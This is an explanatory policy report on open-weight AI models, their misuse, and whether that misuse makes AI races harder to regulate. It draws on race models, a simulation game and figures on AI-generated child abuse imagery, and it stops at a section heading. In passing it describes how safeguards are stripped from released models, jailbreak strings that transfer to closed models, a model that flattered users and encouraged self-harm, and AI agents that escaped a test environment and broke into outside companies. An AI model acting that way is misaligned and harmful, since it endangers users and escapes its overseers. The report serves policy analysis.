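# Misuse of open-weight AI models and the difficulty of regulating AI races

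## What open-weight models are and how their misuse could obstruct rules against racing

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that some of these models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones are now Chinese. With closed models, such as the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API).

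Open release raises two worries. The first is that criminals and hostile states may use the models to do harm. The second is that this harm, and the fact that released models cannot be recalled, may make it harder for governments to slow competition among AI developers. This second worry depends on a much longer argument, and a person can accept that misuse happens while doubting that it makes competition harder to regulate.

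### Basic terms

People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that an open-source software licence has to meet ten criteria, including free access to the source code and no discrimination against any group or field of use. Meta described Llama 2 as open source, but its licence excluded commercial developers with more than 700 million monthly users and barred anyone from training other language models on Llama 2's outputs. In the strict sense, an open-source AI model also comes with its training code and information about its training data. The paper uses the term loosely, for any model the public can download for free, so its arguments apply to open-weight models generally.

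The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The levels after that offer access through chat apps, APIs, and APIs that let customers adapt the model. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are at the next level, where the weights are public. At the most open level, the developer releases the weights, data and code without restrictions on use. The risk of misuse rises most when the weights become public. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse after that, because breaches are hard to trace and a licence will not deter someone planning a serious crime.

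Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language might fine-tune one to serve them better. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, and Seger and colleagues say it requires roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate course in machine learning. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It needs only the other model's answers, so keeping that model's weights secret does not prevent it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers, defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a cheap way for Chinese companies to build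 better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.

Safeguards are the training and outside controls meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recommends layering such safeguards because each one has weaknesses.

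How well a safeguard survives release depends on where it is built in. A filter outside the model is the weakest. Seger and colleagues report that a user could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can undo them. "Unlearning" aims to remove harmful knowledge after training, but the November 2025 update cites work that reversed it with fewer than 100 training examples. Leaving harmful material out of the training data holds up better. The 2026 report says this is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though it may remove some useful abilities. It seems to suit specialised knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,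 2026) treats it as an open question whether this method can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, because the two use much the same skills.

### What a developer loses on publishing weights

Suppose a company runs a closed model and a customer uses it to write malicious software. The company can spot the requests in its logs, close the account, and change the model or its filters so that the same requests no longer work. If the problem is serious enough, it can take the whole model offline. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't do any of these things to the copies other people run.

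The first safeguard a developer loses is monitoring, because requests now run on other people's computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes two remaining ways to look for misuse. A developer can watch for abuse of comparable closed systems and infer that something similar is happening with the open model, or study the modified copies that people post on public sites. Watermarks in a model's outputs and "fingerprints" that link a modified copy to its original may help, though both are harder to maintain when users control the model. The developer also can no longer see how users fine-tune the model. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the customer's training data, but no one checks the data when users fine-tune a model on their own machines.

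Developers of closed models can check who their customers are, enforce rules on use, and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an account or further permission, so the developer cannot cut off their access.

The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Most honest users may well switch. As Seger and colleagues pointed out in 2023, malicious users have every reason to keep the flawed version, because they want to exploit the flaw.

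Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show that developers cannot recall open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove the copies people have already saved. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of the first Llama model within a week of Meta offering it to approved researchers only.

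Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that, when added to a prompt, make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Even the Microsoft letter, which argues for open weights, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter counters that closed models fail too, and there is evidence for that. According to the November 2025 update, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. But a developer who withholds a model can still release it later, whereas no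 safeguard can make a release reversible.

### Why competitors cut safety effort, and what pacing rules look like

Safety work takes time and staff that a company could use to get its next model out. A company that stops to test loses customers and investors to rivals that are rushing, and it can gain ground on careful rivals by rushing itself. So each company has a reason to hurry whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone went slower. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies. Governments face a similar problem when they fear that a rival state will get ahead.

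Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which AI workers asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with that diagnosis but disagrees with most of Amodei's argument, because he does not trust Amodei or his peers to regulate themselves.

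A pacing rule is a law or agreement meant to slow frontier development, or to remove the advantage a company gets from cutting safety effort. It can take several forms:

- A licence makes a developer get permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Seger and colleagues listed licensing among the options for governments in 2023.
- A compute threshold sets an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It spares small developers, but fine-tuning needs so little computation that a modified copy of a powerful model could stay under the line.
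- Shared duties put the same costs on every frontier developer. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill that would require regular audits by licensed outside firms.
- A speed limit restricts how fast capabilities may grow. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on one, with government support.
- An agreed pause stops some kinds of development for a time, on condition that the others stop too.

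All of these measures depend on whom they cover. A shared burden removes the reward for recklessness only if the reckless competitor bears it too, and open weights may help competitors avoid it.

### Five routes from open weights to weaker rules

There are five arguments that open weights obstruct pacing rules, and some could fail without the others failing. Short names will make them easier to follow in the later cases.

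The problem of *reach* is that rules bind developers, but not copies that people have already downloaded or models that companies release from another country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei makes a similar point about proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, saying that the people likely to misuse such models are mostly not legitimate American businesses. The United States also cannot count on China to stop the releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recounts that observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both encouraging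 open source and ensuring security and control, which Webster reads as a balance the government has yet to strike.

The law's limited reach is a strong objection to rules about how people use existing models. It is a weaker objection to pacing rules, which govern the training of new models, because having a copy of an existing model does not put someone in the race to train the next one. Limited reach matters for pacing mainly when the developers outside the law's reach are themselves close to the frontier.

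A rule that slows only some developers shrinks their *lead* over those it doesn't cover. Axios found American AI companies and policymakers worried that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The lead is small. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

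Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, and he considers the backing of an authoritarian state far more important than whether the resulting models are open. A Chinese company using distillation would narrow the gap just as well if it kept its weights secret. Open release also gives every other follower a finished model to start from. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in a commentary after the October 2023 US executive order on AI that because open models are already trained, restrictions on advanced chips may hold China back less than intended.

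People also disagree about how much a lead matters. An Anthropic essay on two possible futures for 2028 argues that democracies must stay ahead and should not make it easier for China's government to catch up. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the ChinAI newsletter, disputes its assumption that powerful new abilities will be put to use almost immediately. If armies and industries take years to adopt a new model, a country gives up little by losing a few months of its lead, and the argument for protecting that lead is much weaker.

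Misuse of open models may divert political attention from racing. An incident may draw a government into a quick rule on that one harm, such as a law against a particular kind of fake image, and leave it with less time and political will to regulate the race as a whole. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI changes fast and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. It is therefore understandable that a legislature would start with a harm it can document. But this does not show that passing a narrow law makes a broad one less likely, since the narrow law might just as easily give officials the experience and staff to attempt something larger.

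Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to that more hopeful reading. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), US congressman Gottheimer cites this and similar escapes by Anthropic's models as reasons for mandatory rules and for backing the petition. State legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws called such behaviour "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei says the OpenAI incident was one of two things that persuaded him to call for slower progress. So incidents can lead people to ask for broad regulation. But these incidents involved closed models and no human criminal, and they seemed to result from the race itself. If an extortion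 gang used a downloaded model, lawmakers might think about policing instead.

If criminals have capable open models, those who protect hospitals or power grids will want better ones for *defence*, which gives developers a respectable reason to build them quickly. The Microsoft letter says that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers. An OpenAI spokesperson, in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), called for a national framework that would, among other things, get "the most powerful AI tools" to cyber defenders. Neither was arguing against pacing, but a politician who opposes it could easily use the same argument. Faster development may also make the attacks worse, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them as well as helping defenders repair them.

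The same threat can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after his company's incident that the pace of development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Which conclusion is right depends on what defenders lack. Software defenders may sometimes need better models, which find more flaws to fix, but defenders against biological threats are more likely to need time. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A faster race does little to shorten those years.

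*Opposition* is the most visible of the five. Companies and researchers who rely on open models resist rules that might restrict them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the Microsoft letter, including Nvidia and Amazon. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In an earlier complaint quoted by CSET, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused lobbyists for large companies of talking up the dangers of AI so that governments would require licences, which he thought would slow innovation dramatically. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has likewise warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the big companies they are supposed to restrain.

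The letter does not discuss a slowdown, though, so a company that signed it does not necessarily oppose pacing. OpenAI signed it and, according to Axios, also helped shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google signed the letter and that Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline. A pacing rule would face the signers' opposition to the extent that it burdens open models. A rule that exempts weaker models built by startups and universities, as some industry proposals that Amodei welcomes would do, might provoke much less opposition.

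### The case for open release

The broadest argument for open weights is that they spread power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it would be much more dangerous for a few companies' private systems to supply everyone's information than for people to misuse open models. The Microsoft letter adds that a world with only a few closed models has only a few points of failure. Seger and colleagues agree that openness has the benefit of widening control over AI, even though they recommend against releasing some models. This benefit is limited because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads one becomes independent of its maker but gains no say in what the maker builds next.

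Open weights also let outsiders do research that a company might not allow or think of. Casper and colleagues, who also catalogue the risks, say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research. Open-weight models are usually compared to open-source software, where many people look for bugs and volunteers fix them. Seger and colleagues doubt the comparison holds, because flaws in a model take more effort to study, and the fixes are often not simple and may not reach users. They would rather give approved researchers special access to closed models. That would allow some of the same research, but the company would still decide who gets access.

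Open-weight models can help protect privacy, a benefit few critics of open release dispute. A clinic or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to anyone else.

Open models may also weaken the incentive to race. If a cheap open model can do most of what an expensive closed one does, being first earns less money and investors have less reason to fund a race. CSET lists this effect among the risks of openness because lower revenue could discourage investment in research, but someone who wants development to slow down may consider it a benefit. Parts of the market do fit this pattern. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are becoming commodities, and cites data from the coding tool Cursor showing that the most-used model changed nearly every month of 2025. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI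 Leadership*, suggests that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. Yet in July 2026 Axios described the construction of AI infrastructure as the most expensive bet of its kind in history, so investors are still spending heavily. A company whose advantage lasts only a few weeks might also respond by developing models faster.

Few of the people named here want all models open or all of them closed. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban, but wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, with release where it is safe and delay otherwise. Bengio and colleagues, whose report makes no policy recommendations, describe judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already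 allow. They warn that many small increases can still add up to a large risk.

Much of the disagreement depends on how capable the models are, which has changed since the debate began. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought existing models had arguably not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. They cited Anthropic's view that models gave only slight help with the misuse of biology, and that this could change in two to three years. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Those safeguards included real-time monitoring, which developers cannot maintain once the weights are public.

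## What race models and a simulation game predict about open release

Open weights may shorten a careful developer's lead, and the resulting harm depends on how developers behave when rivals get close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this behaviour, which later papers on AI races still cite.

### Why a race lowers safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the safety level the winner chose.

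A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. At higher values, cutting corners helps less relative to skill.

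In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This can happen because a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, each time it wins instead of a rival. But it also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, seε/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, which happens at s = µ/(en). If this number is above 1, they choose full safety.

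With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Safety falls because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on it, not because the teams are more reckless by temperament.

Teams choose different safety levels when they know more. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the nearest rival, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader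 can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

The table puts numbers into the paper's formulas. They are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
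| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is always lower when there is less enmity (e) between teams or when capability matters more (a higher µ). Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They add that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they would need for an agreement.

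### What open release would change

The 2013 paper does not discuss open-weight models. What follows applies its formulas to them and is not a result of the paper.

Open release could increase the number of teams, but only if the weights help someone train a competitive successor. If a strong open model brought three more developers into a two-team race, the risk in the simplest version of the race model would rise from 50% to 80%.

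An open release could also narrow the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. Suppose all capabilities are public, enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and its nearest rival's is 0.5. The leader keeps a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If an open model lifts the rival to 0.8, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Theft or distillation would have the same effect. But a release that helps only the teams further back, without bringing any of them past the second, doesn't change the chance of disaster in this example, because the leader responds only to its nearest rival.

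Bostrom later made a similar argument, without the mathematics, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He reasons that if every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them will be near the frontier. He imagines a system that needs another six months of safety work after everything else is finished. In a close race, a leader who does that work may lose the lead to someone less careful. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead could use a safety method that makes the system run a hundred times slower and still stay ahead. A larger group near the front is also more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards, and its members will find it harder to agree on restraint. Bostrom also expects open science and code to make AI harder for a government to nationalise, because development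 would be spread over more places and countries.

By openness he mainly meant publishing source code and research promptly, as many leading laboratories then did. Publishing weights may reveal less about how to build a model, but it gives followers the product of a training run they didn't pay for. That could help a follower more than a research paper would, or less if the follower lacks the ability to do the next training run.

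Bostrom also gives reasons why openness could improve safety. Outsiders who can examine a system may correct its developers' optimism about its safety. He thinks people delude themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can test. Outsiders may also care more about safety as a public good. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed first.

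In the race model, that last effect is a fall in enmity, and it can be large. When nobody knows any capability, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by enmity, so going from two teams to four leaves the risk at 50% if enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. But a release today lowers enmity only if rivals believe they will share in tomorrow's system, and Bostrom points out that a developer who can return to secrecy at the critical moment can't credibly promise to share. Yet he thinks early openness does less harm to safety, since the information would probably have spread before the critical stage anyway. He calls his analysis tentative, but thinks that losing the option to slow down is an important harm.

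More recent theory partly supports the 2013 model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This seems to contradict the 2013 model's finding that ignorance is safest, but teams in that model race once and make no agreements. Each firm trying to keep to a slower pace presumably needs to see whether the other is doing so. Open weights would help only a little, because they show what a released model can do, not what its developer's unreleased models can do.

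*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so a taste for risk did not fully explain them. The formulas with public capabilities put the pressure on the leader, whereas this experiment points to the player who is behind. Open weights that helped a trailing company catch up might therefore make that company more careful and the leader less so.

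A forum post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, gives a more exact version of the argument that good free models make racing less profitable. It assumes that a closed model earns money in proportion to its advantage over the best free one. Suppose a company's model is worth 10, the free model is worth 6, and the company could upgrade to 14. The upgrade raises its income from 4 to 8, a gain of 4. If the free model improves to 12, the company earns nothing with its old model and 2 with the new one, so the upgrade is worth only half as much. The effect is plausible for companies that depend on sales. States have other reasons to race, and a government that had given up on competing might start spending heavily once its researchers could learn from a strong open model.

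### How rules affect release, and whom release helps

Developers decide whether to publish their models, and the law can influence them, but the discussion so far has treated release as an event outside their control. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the decision as part of a winner-takes-all research race, with open weights as a form of partial openness. It shows that even determining whether certain stable outcomes exist is, in general, computationally very hard.

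*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler situation with two players and a regulator. The "generalist" owns a general-purpose model, which the "specialist" adapts to a particular field, such as medicine or law. Before they start, the regulator sets a threshold θ on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, and a penalty p for any model below it. The penalty represents the cost of legal duties that open models are exempt from. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements.

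The two players first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve but more expensive for it to run. The generalist saves on hosting and gains some reputation, but loses fees and must pay to prepare the release.

The paper solves the game backwards, starting with the specialist's best response, to find an equilibrium in which neither player can do better at any stage by changing course. With a weak model (a performance of 0.1), an even division of fees and very low running costs, the specialist barely improves the model if the generalist keeps it almost closed. At an openness of 0.5, the specialist's best choice raises performance to about 0.29.

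The generalist compares the penalty with the cost of meeting the threshold. It is indifferent between staying closed and opening the model to the threshold when

p = θ × (fees lost + cost of release − reputation gained − hosting costs saved).

If the regulator demands a lot of openness but sets a small penalty, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which costs both players money. If the required openness and the penalty are both extreme, the generalist may withdraw the model altogether. Better-chosen rules can benefit both players when the original model is weak, because the specialist's improvements create enough extra revenue to share. When the original model is strong, a rule can at most shift revenue from the generalist to the specialist.

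A pacing rule that exempted open models would work like this penalty. It would give developers a reason to publish their models, especially those with weaker models, who have less fee income to lose. Developers of the best models might treat the legal duties as a business expense. Followers would probably release more open models while the frontier stayed closed. The model can't be used to predict whether this would speed up the race, because Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition between several general-purpose developers. They also generally assume that openness is good.

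Other models cover misuse after release, which matters for the argument that defenders need better AI quickly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that keeping a model closed delays only people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. A year after the developer withholds the model, about 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release would therefore help the defenders more. But it would help small-time criminals most, because they might never have found a substitute. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. His numbers are not measurements,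 so they don't establish which policy is best for any real model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports giving defenders a head start. In its simulations of attack and defence, based on real model releases, public release led to a "Red Queen's race", in which both sides keep improving and neither gets ahead. The outcome improved when defenders temporarily had a more capable model than attackers. This weakens the case for faster development as a form of defence, because better models offer little protection when everyone has them, and publishing the weights ends the defenders' head start.

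### What players did in a simulated race

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, people play the governments, so unlike the governments in these models, they can learn, panic or change their minds. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The basic game has four teams, two for states and two for large technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. Teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort among projects, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often with the help of dice. If a team reaches the most advanced kind of AI, another roll helps determine whether it is safe.

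The findings come from the game's three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led the collection of the findings. The facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and Saeri used these records to prepare notes that refreshed their memories. Each facilitator then listed what policymakers need to know, what patterns recurred in play, and how their own views had changed. They grouped and discussed their answers in a joint session.

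This is a reasonable way to gather experience, but the results are what three people remembered and agreed on. Most results are described as "usual" or "common", without a count. The three had also exchanged lessons throughout, so their memories were not independent, as the paper acknowledges. Most players were from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to do so.

Government teams usually reacted to problems only after they appeared. Some government players focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons even when companies were pursuing mass automation of jobs or the most advanced AI. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early, then moved to other matters. In a typical example, the game's global stability score fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unsolved problems caused by AI and hostile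 acts between the United States and China.

These results resemble the attention route, in which visible harms take up the time that governments need to regulate the race. However, the designers built much of this pattern into the game. Companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and the designers deliberately made technical progress faster than they expected. The players' failure to escape is still interesting, especially since many of them knew the subject. But it is weak evidence of how often real governments would fail, and the misinformation that occupied the players did not have to come from open models.

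Few games produced a deal to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and in those that did, at least one team with substantial research resources usually defected. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying, and cheating was easier if the parties had put little work into verification. No team in any game chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators almost always offered that choice. Outcomes were often better in games where players agreed to pause before any team faced that choice.

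The defectors had their own laboratories and did not need anyone's published weights, so these broken deals support the case for verifying agreements more than the case for limiting open release. Theft was the closest thing to open release that regularly occurred, because it also gives a follower the leader's work, though secretly and to only one rival. Teams often stole model weights or research secrets, and a theft late in the game could suddenly change who was ahead and start a conflict.

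Gruetzemacher and colleagues list "open sourcing advanced technologies" among the ways a powerful actor can raise risk, along with racing ahead and building autonomous weapons or cyberweapons. But they say that firms promoting open-source models, such as Mistral and Meta, were difficult to model, and the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. The game is therefore weak evidence on open release, and the warning is better read as the researchers' judgement than as something their players demonstrated.

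## Open image generators and child sexual abuse imagery

In August 2022, the London-based company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. It ran on a home computer with a good graphics card, and hobbyists and businesses soon adapted it for uses such as game art and advertising. Within a year, some people were also using it to make sexual images of children. Researchers can use models of AI races only to explore what open release might do, but for this misuse they can study more than three years of figures and a series of laws.

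### Why offenders preferred downloadable models

Someone who runs a downloaded image generator on their own computer avoids a hosted service's refusals, records and possible police reports. They can also switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

The freedom to retrain the model probably mattered even more, since customers of a closed service have no retrained model to pass on. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders retrain ordinary image models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

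The IWF said in 2023 that offenders on online forums were discussing open-source models. A news article from that September, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, contrasts these models with closed tools such as OpenAI's Dall-E. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, told members of the House of Lords that people were using open models to create "some of the most heinous things out there". Stability AI replied to similar reports by saying that it prohibited illegal uses "across our platforms" (also recorded by the Centre), but this prohibition could not cover copies on other people's computers.

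The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM* summarises a 2023 study by Stanford University researchers and the child-safety group Thorn. The study found that open-source enthusiasts' legitimate work had made adult images steadily more realistic, and that offenders used the same models and techniques to depict children.

### What the IWF has counted

The IWF's first detailed count covered a single dark-web forum in September 2023. According to The Decoder, it found 20,254 AI-generated images there, and twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 that looked potentially criminal. IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) reported that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 were so realistic that the law would treat them like photographs of real abuse. Because the forum existed for people who share such material, the study showed that these people had taken up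 AI but did not measure how common the images were elsewhere.

The IWF's routine work covers much more of the internet. Its analysts confirmed 51 reports of AI-generated abuse imagery in 2023 and 245 in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. A report usually concerns one web address, which may hold many images. The table separates still images from videos because the published totals often combine them. The still-image figures for 2024 and 2025 are the IWF's totals for realistic material minus the videos.

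| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,590 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included in the count |

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in realistic AI material in 2025. All of that growth came from video, while still images fell by about a third. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos it saw.

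In October 2026 the IWF announced it had found more AI images in six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 4,512, slightly below the one in the table. InternetUA (2026) notes that the new count covers only still images. The 40% rise overstates the longer trend a little because 2025 was a low year for stills. At this rate, though, 2026 would still far exceed 2024.

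These counts include only what analysts found, which depends on where they looked and what the public reported. The IWF labels an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests it is. As the images get harder to tell from photographs, the IWF will probably miss more of them.

The figures also don't show which models people used, and the IWF does not record this systematically. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that offenders began using several open-source video models as soon as developers released them in 2025, and that this may have contributed to the jump in videos. The forum discussions and the trade in retrained models are good evidence that serious offenders prefer open weights, but they don't establish what share of the images came from open models, or how many of the same people would have found another tool without open models.

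### What withdrawing the data and the models achieved

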